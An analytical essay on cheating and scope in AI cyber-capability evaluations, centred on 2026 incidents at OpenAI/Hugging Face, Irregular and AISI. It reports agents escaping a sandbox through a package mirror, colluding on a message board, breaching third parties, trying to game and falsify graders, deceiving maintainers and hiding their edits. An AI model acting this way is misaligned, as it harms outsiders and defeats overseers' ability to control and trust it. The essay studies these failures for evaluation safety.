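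Finding an answer on the open web is harder to classify, since real attackers use search engines too. CAISI's test is whether the information would be available in the situation the task imitates. A CTF write-up fails because companies don't publish walkthroughs for breaking into their own networks, but documentation for a programming language passes. Kouremetis and colleagues similarly considered it acceptable to search for a general attack technique, but not for the competition's name along with "writeup".

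Whether finding and using a published exploit for an old vulnerability counts as cheating depends on what the test measures. A real attacker would certainly use one, so a test of how much damage a model could do might reasonably allow it. CAISI forbids it on CVE-Bench because that benchmark measures whether the model can develop an exploit itself.

A model that mistakes a real site for its target is neither cheating nor compromising the harness, because it isn't trying to take a shortcut and the site is not part of the harness. Chaos Labs' *Capture the Flag* describes a Claude test run in which the model eventually recognised that a host was real and belonged to someone else, and stopped. This kind of mistake may be the most harmful case in the table, because the damage falls on an outsider who never agreed to the test.

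Some unexpected solutions are legitimate. OpenAI reports that most of the CTF solutions its o1 models found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. One task was supposed to need an advanced programming technique, but a simple one worked. The model still attacked the right target by permitted means, so it earned the flag. Such solutions can still mislead people about a task's difficulty. OpenAI cites these shortcuts as part of the reason the o1 models did better on professional-level tasks than on college-level ones.

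The "usually" in the table is there for tests like ExploitGym, whose grader accepts only exploits of the intended flaw.

### Can a hacking test forbid unintended routes?

One objection is that hacking consists of finding unintended routes, so a test that forbids them seems to penalise the skill it measures. The security expert Bruce Schneier defines a hack as something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, he writes that "Hacking is not cheating", because a hacker follows the system's rules. A model that gets the flag from a badly configured management service has found a weakness and used it.

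The objection confuses the intentions of the software's author with those of the test's designer. Every exploit violates the author's intentions, and a hacking test has to reward that, but an exploit is cheating only if it also violates the designer's. An evaluator can therefore forbid attacks on the grader and still welcome any attack on the target, however strange.

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, already work under this kind of restriction. According to the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a project's scope defines what they may test, and its rules of engagement define how. Testers who neglect these preparations can end up in legal trouble. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* adds that the rules are agreed before the test begins and give the team authority to act without asking permission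 at each step. That definition comes from a guide by Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), so the practice long predates AI agents.

Scope can also rule out methods. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* prohibits denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, and requires the client's approval before testers create new accounts or change passwords. Those rules would have forbidden GPT-4o's flood of data, but they would also have forbidden the intended solution, which made the server stop responding too. There is no universal list of fair methods, so the client or the evaluator has to decide what they want to find out and what they are willing to risk.

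*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can hack well and still respect limits on what they may do. In each of its 30 tasks, the only way to the flag lies outside the scope. Each model tried every task first without restrictions, to measure its skill, and then with a stated scope, to measure its restraint. In one task, the model has an ordinary helpdesk account and must get a code from a ticket it cannot see. It can do this by using a hidden function to assign the ticket to itself. This is the solution in the unrestricted version, but a violation in the restricted one, where the instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket.

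Skill and restraint turned out to be quite separate:

| Model | Tasks solved with no restrictions | Restricted runs that stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |

The model that was better at hacking stayed in scope twice as often, so a model can evidently respect limits without being bad at hacking, contrary to the objection. The violation rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because these tasks had no legitimate solution.

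Submitted flags alone would have been a poor measure of which models broke the rules. Across eight models, 227 restricted runs ended with a submitted flag, which proves a violation. An AI judge reported another 331 violations in runs without a submitted flag. In 46 of those, the model had obtained the flag through a forbidden action but never submitted it. The judge was somewhat too strict. An expert checked 50 of the runs it had marked as violations and confirmed 36.

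The comparison with penetration testing is limited because criminals, unlike penetration testers, have no rules of engagement. A model's success outside the scope may still be evidence of what it could do for a criminal. Evaluators have good reason not to count a flag obtained that way, but they should still examine how the model got it.

Scope can also be hard to apply. Caldwell and colleagues had five experts judge whether a violation had occurred in each of 100 runs, and the experts were unanimous on only 68. Across all eight models, violations were about as common under a detailed official brief as under a short, casual message. More precise wording did help CAISI, whose AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms after it rewrote its rules to specify what models could and could not look up.

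## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. It is the most fully documented harness compromise on the public record. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1) and never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes IM1 as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

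Staff from the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research later examined the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents to IM1 and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The intended isolation

OpenAI gave each run its own container, where the agent could use a command line and programming tools. The ExploitGym containers had no direct internet access, and agents in separate runs had no approved way to communicate.

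OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package service from JFrog, because the agents needed to install ordinary software packages. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and stored them, so the containers never had to contact outside sites themselves.

This made Artifactory a weak point. The agents could reach it and it could reach the internet, so an agent that gained control of it could reach the internet too. Artifactory also did not separate its users' activity, so agents in one test container could see what agents in others were downloading.

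### Warnings in May and June

The first signs appeared during training, when OpenAI accidentally gave agents some tasks they could not complete. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file behind. On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

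Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. They did not have to exploit anything to do this, since OpenAI had given them a shared login to the service. Over the next two months, OpenAI staff came across the problem at least three times:

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
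| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of Artifactory during an ExploitGym evaluation and scanned the internal network | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found signs of the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline |

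After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the known route to administrator control and rebuilt Artifactory, which also erased the messages. It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or realise how much the communication between agents mattered. But the team in May had seen an agent using the board, and the responders in June had identified it. The company's repairs fixed one flaw in Artifactory but did not address the agents' tendency to look for others.

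Erasing the messages also could not undo what IM1 had learned. OpenAI had trained it while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. In one training run that contributed to IM1, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response. TheZvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, still criticises the company's technical report for lacking self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. The criticism seems fair for the June alert, because OpenAI reports the advice to let the run continue but gives no reason for it.

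### From the restart to the breach

The new ExploitGym experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the public internet again. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started about three hours earlier.

Late that evening, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help in Artifactory. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and a few agents coordinated it by handing out hundreds of assignments.

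On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run CyberGym. This gave them a base outside OpenAI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said that Modal's platform was not compromised and that the customer had left an endpoint open, which let anyone on the internet run code there. OpenAI says the agents also exploited the application to get full control of the customer's container. The agents therefore benefited from the customer's mistake but still needed some hacking skill.

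On July 10, an agent found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on July 11, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and at about 16:00 UTC an agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level or host-level access in several clusters (groups of connected machines).

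By the end, they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts, databases and the company's messaging platform.

About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that were active on the board around the time the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

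The attack had mostly subsided before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

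### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first noticed the intrusion through an AI system that sorts security alerts, and concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on the company's own machines.

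The company followed this with a technical timeline in late July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which reports about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read some operational records about search queries.

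The agents took little customer data compared with the access they had, which fits the view that their target was the test, not Hugging Face's customers. But Hugging Face reconstructed the attack partly from logs recovered from the Modal sandbox, so its count includes only the actions it could recover.

### Detection and disclosure

Agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems. On July 13, they regained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI detected the new activity only on July 19, when a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Much of the worst damage inside OpenAI occurred between the alert and this response, when agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a host machine and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

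OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It connected the agents to the incident on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

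OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21 in a joint announcement with Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI added that its models had also used leaked credentials to enter one account on each of four other services during the incident. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Schneier asked why the US government was not charging OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet.

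### Unsolved tasks and long runs

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

An unsolved task may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues put the share of impossible tasks at 30% to 40%, an estimate they attribute to the benchmark's designers. That is higher than the share of tasks that have gone unsolved, probably because OpenAI accepted any correct flag, so a model could pass a task by exploiting a different flaw when the intended one was useless.

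OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they could reason for longer, and it had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, because an agent that cannot solve its task may keep going until its budget runs out, which gives it more time to find the board.

These conditions limit what the participation figures show about the models' propensity to attack outside systems. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI launched. Many of the 1,200 had tasks they could not solve, and on the board they saw hundreds of other agents taking part. The 90% figure describes agents in that situation, and a typical ExploitGym agent would have been much less likely to join an attack.

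### What happened to the scores

Within hours of creating the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks without exploiting the target, so they did not need to break into Hugging Face to get flags. One agent confirmed the method by comparing its result with a flag it had extracted from its own target.

But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected its transcript judge to reject flags obtained without exploiting the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already contained a flag from the shortcut, because they thought the judge would detect the flag and disqualify the agent.

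OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such judge and checked only the flag, so the agents could have achieved perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. They spent days trying to get around a judge that did not exist, and OpenAI concludes that this did not improve their scores.

The scores may still have been invalid. If agents had submitted shortcut flags for all 198 unsolved tasks, they would have raised the benchmark score by 22 percentage points without exploiting any target. Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so their investigation cannot show how many passes were false.

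The message board could also distort scores by letting agents work together. Some agents with the same task formed teams to find the intended solution. If a team succeeded, the exploit would be real, but the score would reflect the team's work, when OpenAI meant to test agents working alone.

Other agents probably lowered their own scores by running experiments for the group, which wanted to know how the grader worked and whether a broken target would restart. Some of these experiments risked ruining the task of the agent that ran them. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed after others told it to sacrifice its run, although it is unclear how that experiment ended. A low score from such a run would be a poor measure of the agent's hacking skill.

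The larger projects on the board aimed to replace the targets with easier ones, alter the agents' transcripts and interfere with the grader. Agents built easier versions of many targets and placed some in Artifactory, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran them. The agents learned the beginning of the command that started the grader. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, which all appeared to be small trials. By July 13, the agents had found no general way past the check they imagined.

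On July 19, an agent took control of the connections to its live target. About half an hour later, agents captured a flag with a working exploit, which OpenAI lists as a solution to the intended challenge. A test environment can therefore yield a genuine solution within an hour of its harness being compromised.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The published accounts differ on the agents' main aim. In its first announcement, OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Hugging Face also concluded that the agents were trying to steal test solutions. In its August account, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but added that agents often reasoned about how to satisfy the grader.

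Wijk and colleagues think that understanding the grader mattered more. They had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and label every motive that appeared in the agents' reasoning:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
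| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting a target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or earlier runs for about 30%.

The two motives overlap because a record of an earlier run might both contain a working exploit and reveal how the grader had judged that run. An agent that already had its flag could still have reason to look for a solution, since copying an exploit of the intended flaw might satisfy the judge it expected. The 60% figure is also uncertain because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail.

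Even so, their explanation is probably the better one. It draws on the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from logs of what the agents did. It also explains why agents kept attacking when they already had correct flags and often believed their tasks were impossible. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to cheat, through solution contamination if they meant to steal solutions, or grader gaming if they meant to learn how to satisfy the judge without the intended exploit.

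Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is evidence against Fortune's (2026) early suggestion that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That can still be true, since an agent can know it lacks permission without wanting to cause damage.

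A few agents refused to take part. Others set narrower limits. One vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner from the hijacked Modal application because it considered this social engineering. These concerns rarely changed what agents did, and other agents could override them. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

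### Limits of the outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

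They also disclose a conflict of interest. They did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The agreed scope of the investigation ran from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. Their report is therefore strong evidence about how the agents behaved on the board, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings.

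Within that scope, they had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between July 7 and July 13. They could not run IM1 themselves because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

A bigger weakness is that the three investigators could not read that much material in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have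 noticed.

The agents could also have altered the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had regained administrator control of the service that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, because they saw no successful deletions and little reason for agents to try. However, they had no transcripts from after July 13, when deleting messages would have been easiest.

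## Air gaps, restricted networks and open internet access

How much of the outside world a model can reach during a hacking test affects whom it can harm and what its score means. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by breaking through a barrier. In two other sets of tests that became public the same summer, the models already had internet access, which one evaluator had left on by mistake and the other had granted on purpose.

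### Degrees of isolation

Evaluators can choose between roughly four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the model can reach | What it protects | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside path | Only the machines in the test | Outside organisations, and the test against answers published online | The model has only the tools and documents that evaluators installed beforehand |
| Package mirror | A local service that supplies software packages | Nearly the same, as long as the mirror holds | The model can install common tools but cannot search the web |
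| Filtered proxy | Addresses on an approved list | Every site not on the list | The model can use only the sources that evaluators thought of |
| Open access | The whole internet | Only the evaluator's own systems, if the sandbox holds | Very little |

A strict air gap leaves no network path between the test environment and outside systems. Tests of commercial models rarely use an air gap this strict, because the model usually runs on its developer's servers and the harness has to send it requests. The rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore permit one outside connection, to the model's API. Evaluators should keep the access keys outside the test environment and check the configuration before every evaluation.

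A package mirror can be a weaker barrier than it looks, as OpenAI's experience with Artifactory showed. A weakness of filtered proxies is that some of the most useful sites both supply software and accept material from their users. The most serious episode in AISI's test took place on one such site, GitHub.

Real attackers download tools and look things up, so a test without internet access can understate how much a model could help them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* makes this argument for controlled internet access, which the firm considers critical to some realistic scenarios. The loss of realism varies by test. On ExploitGym, a model without web access still has most of what it needs. But a cyber range involves many connected steps, and its designers cannot foresee every tool a model will need.

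Internet access can also make a score less realistic, because agents may copy published flags, as some did in *CTFusion*. Points gained that way are weak evidence of how much web access would help in a real attack.

### Accidental access in Irregular's tests

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, all during capture-the-flag tests that Irregular provided.

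The machines were online because of an isolation error, although the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed that the machines were online.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while it was gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) puts the total at seven runs, because one model attacked the same company in four of them:

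| Model | Runs | What it did to real organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, reached a production database, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real |
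| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The first three models used basic techniques and, according to Anthropic, exploited no complex flaws. Even so, of the three organisations in the July report, the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the intrusion. The fourth incident dates from January, so at least some of Irregular's tests were online by mistake about half a year before anyone found out.

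None of these attacks could have captured the flag, because it was on a simulated machine. A model that spends hours attacking the wrong company has less time for the assigned task, so the isolation error could lower its score as well as harm outsiders.

Irregular says its engineers normally check that an invented company name does not belong to anyone, but this time they missed the little-known domain of a real company with the same name. The instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed at those addresses. According to Anthropic, however, the prompts did not limit where the model could look. In the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target before it found the real company.

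OpenAI learned on July 29 that, in the same test, one of its models had also exploited a real website with the fictional target's name, and had then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's data. Meta separately disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular says the name clash affected several customers and that different models attacked the same domain, so the companies' disclosures probably overlap.

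Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. The rates are low for a single run, but Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release.

Irregular's account has drawn criticism, some of it deserved. The firm did not say how many incidents there were. It attributed the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the name clash, but its post does not make that clear. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that an outside reader could not check any of the post's claims.

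In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the firm had not configured its isolation controls for the tests and had fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). That explains why the models were online, but not why nobody checked sooner. Irregular has also promised a white paper on safe testing, including standards for internet access, but gave no date. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

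### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model itself does not behave as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that a model could reasonably take a real company for part of the exercise, because the prompt had ruled out internet access and simulated networks often contain realistic companies. The models' written reasoning seemed to confirm this, since they often called what they saw a simulation.

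By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. It now attributes the attacks partly to two alignment problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

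The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could reach was simulated, in part because the date was in 2026. It also made extensive efforts to open the account it needed, and even tried to find money for a phone number.

To test whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the systems were simulated, Anthropic restarted the model from points within the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but continued to act in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If belief in a simulation had been the main reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

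Two other results support the same conclusion. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the rest of the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

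Opus 4.7 differed in that it recognised that the company was real. It assumed that the company was a permitted target because the name matched and the company was reachable from the exercise network, and it almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A prompt with a clear scope might well have prevented the attacks in these four runs, so the original explanation is more plausible here than for Mythos 5.

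In July, Anthropic cited the internal research model as grounds for "cautious optimism" because it was the newest of the three models and the only one to stop once it realised its target was real. In later tests, however, the model continued its attack in most reruns from the same transcript, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it examined only three of the four incidents in depth. However, the revision moved part of the blame from a misconfigured test to Anthropic's own product, which makes it more credible than a change in the other direction would have been. The revision does not excuse the operational failure, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

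One change in Anthropic's rules addresses both explanations. Prompts should now state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction applies whether or not a connection exists, while a false claim that there is no internet gives a model a reason to dismiss evidence that it is online.

METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. The first agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is not a substitute for those findings, because its three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's August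 risk report and Anthropic could veto publication.

METR (2026) also looked for similar incidents in its own tests and, after a first scan, reported no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

### Deliberate access in AISI's range test

AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

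Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the share of runs that went out of scope is a better comparison of the models than the number of actions. That share was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left in public.

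Contact between runs, such as through OpenAI's message board, can distort scores. AISI's agents had more ways to communicate because they could use any public website.

In the most serious case, an agent tried and failed to trick a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent real people messages, some with harmful files. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no real-world harm but concluded that in several cases it was narrowly avoided, because human vigilance had prevented the damage and no technical barrier would have.

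The scope instructions were incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents should attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* quotes AISI's technical report, which says nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to be careful when they might be dealing with real humans. AISI had not seen the need for such instructions, partly because the developers had already trained the models to follow standards of behaviour.

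In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. AISI thinks that tasks that seem nearly impossible push models towards forbidden methods, which fits the pattern in OpenAI's incident. But the prompt errors do not fully explain the behaviour, because some AISI agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

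The models' reasoning probably contributed too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for AISI and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its human targets were simulated. These reasons closely resemble the biased reasoning Anthropic had found in the Irregular incidents, although AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

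### Isolation defeated, missing or withheld

News reports often grouped the summer's incidents together. They have a good deal in common, but they differ in what they reveal about a model's skill and in what evaluators have to repair:

| | Defeated | Missing by mistake | Withheld on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Irregular's tests | AISI's range test |
| What the model had to do to get online | Exploit an unknown flaw | Nothing | Nothing |
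| What getting online reveals about its skill | A great deal | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the evaluator has to fix | The barrier | The configuration, and the checks on it | The decision to grant access |

Only OpenAI's case is a sandbox escape. ComplexDiscovery also warns against confusing an escape with out-of-scope behaviour. Anthropic's statement that its models never deliberately tried to escape is accurate, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because the models were already online, so the runs cannot show what they would have done behind a working barrier.

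The skill a model needed to get online did not reliably predict how much damage it did. Opus 4.7, for example, deleted a real company's records without having to defeat any isolation. Evaluators who worry only about sophisticated escapes could therefore overlook a cause of serious harm that is much easier to prevent.

Isolation errors may also be common. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. It found no model that had broken through a working sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources.

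Agents went out of scope in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first review found breaches in roughly 0.004%. This roughly 2,000-fold difference does not measure the relative danger of deliberate and accidental access, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed ones, whereas Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations. AISI's figure also comes from one difficult exercise with faulty prompts, and Anthropic's from a large mixture of tests and models.

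US agencies have adopted a definition of a control incident that covers all three situations. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits on the task. An incident can meet this definition even if the model doesn't defeat any barrier. The guidance advises operators to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume.

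### Whether AISI should have allowed open access

Several critics thought AISI's mistake was obvious. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing at all, meaning no limits on what the agents could reach online. Other critics pointed to the timing, according to Inside AI Policy, because AISI's runs began four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

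AISI has accepted much of this. It says that open access was common practice and that the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models. It also says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Four days is not long to redesign a test, but postponing one takes less time. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review, but by then it had found transcripts suggesting that its own models had been online. AISI had no such evidence until July 28, and it ended the runs within an hour of getting it.

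Schneier defended the institute. He told Inside AI Policy that refusing to test the models would be "the stupidest thing to do", because criminals will use them whatever evaluators decide. He thought the agents had clearly gone beyond the assignment but had not broken any explicit prohibition. He doubted better prompts could prevent every such misunderstanding.

That is a good argument for testing, but it does little to justify open access. If prompts cannot reliably keep a model within its scope, there is more reason to use technical limits. AISI could have run the same ranges with a restricted connection and still learned a good deal about what the models can do.

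The better argument for open access is realism, but its strength depends on what the agents needed the internet for. AISI's main practical reason was to let them download tools. A package mirror or a filtered proxy can supply many of those, and AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The agents did not need to contact real people or open accounts on outside services, and AISI considered both outside the test, so blocking them would have had very little effect on the score.

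However, restrictions can lead evaluators to underestimate a model. A proxy that blocked GitHub entirely would have stopped the worst behaviour, but it would also have cut the agents off from many legitimate tools. This is a reason to choose restrictions carefully and report them with the score, but it does not seem strong enough to justify putting people at risk who never agreed to take part.

Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools, according to the legal news service Out-Law. That seems unlikely, at least for AISI, which published a detailed account of its own mistakes and paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

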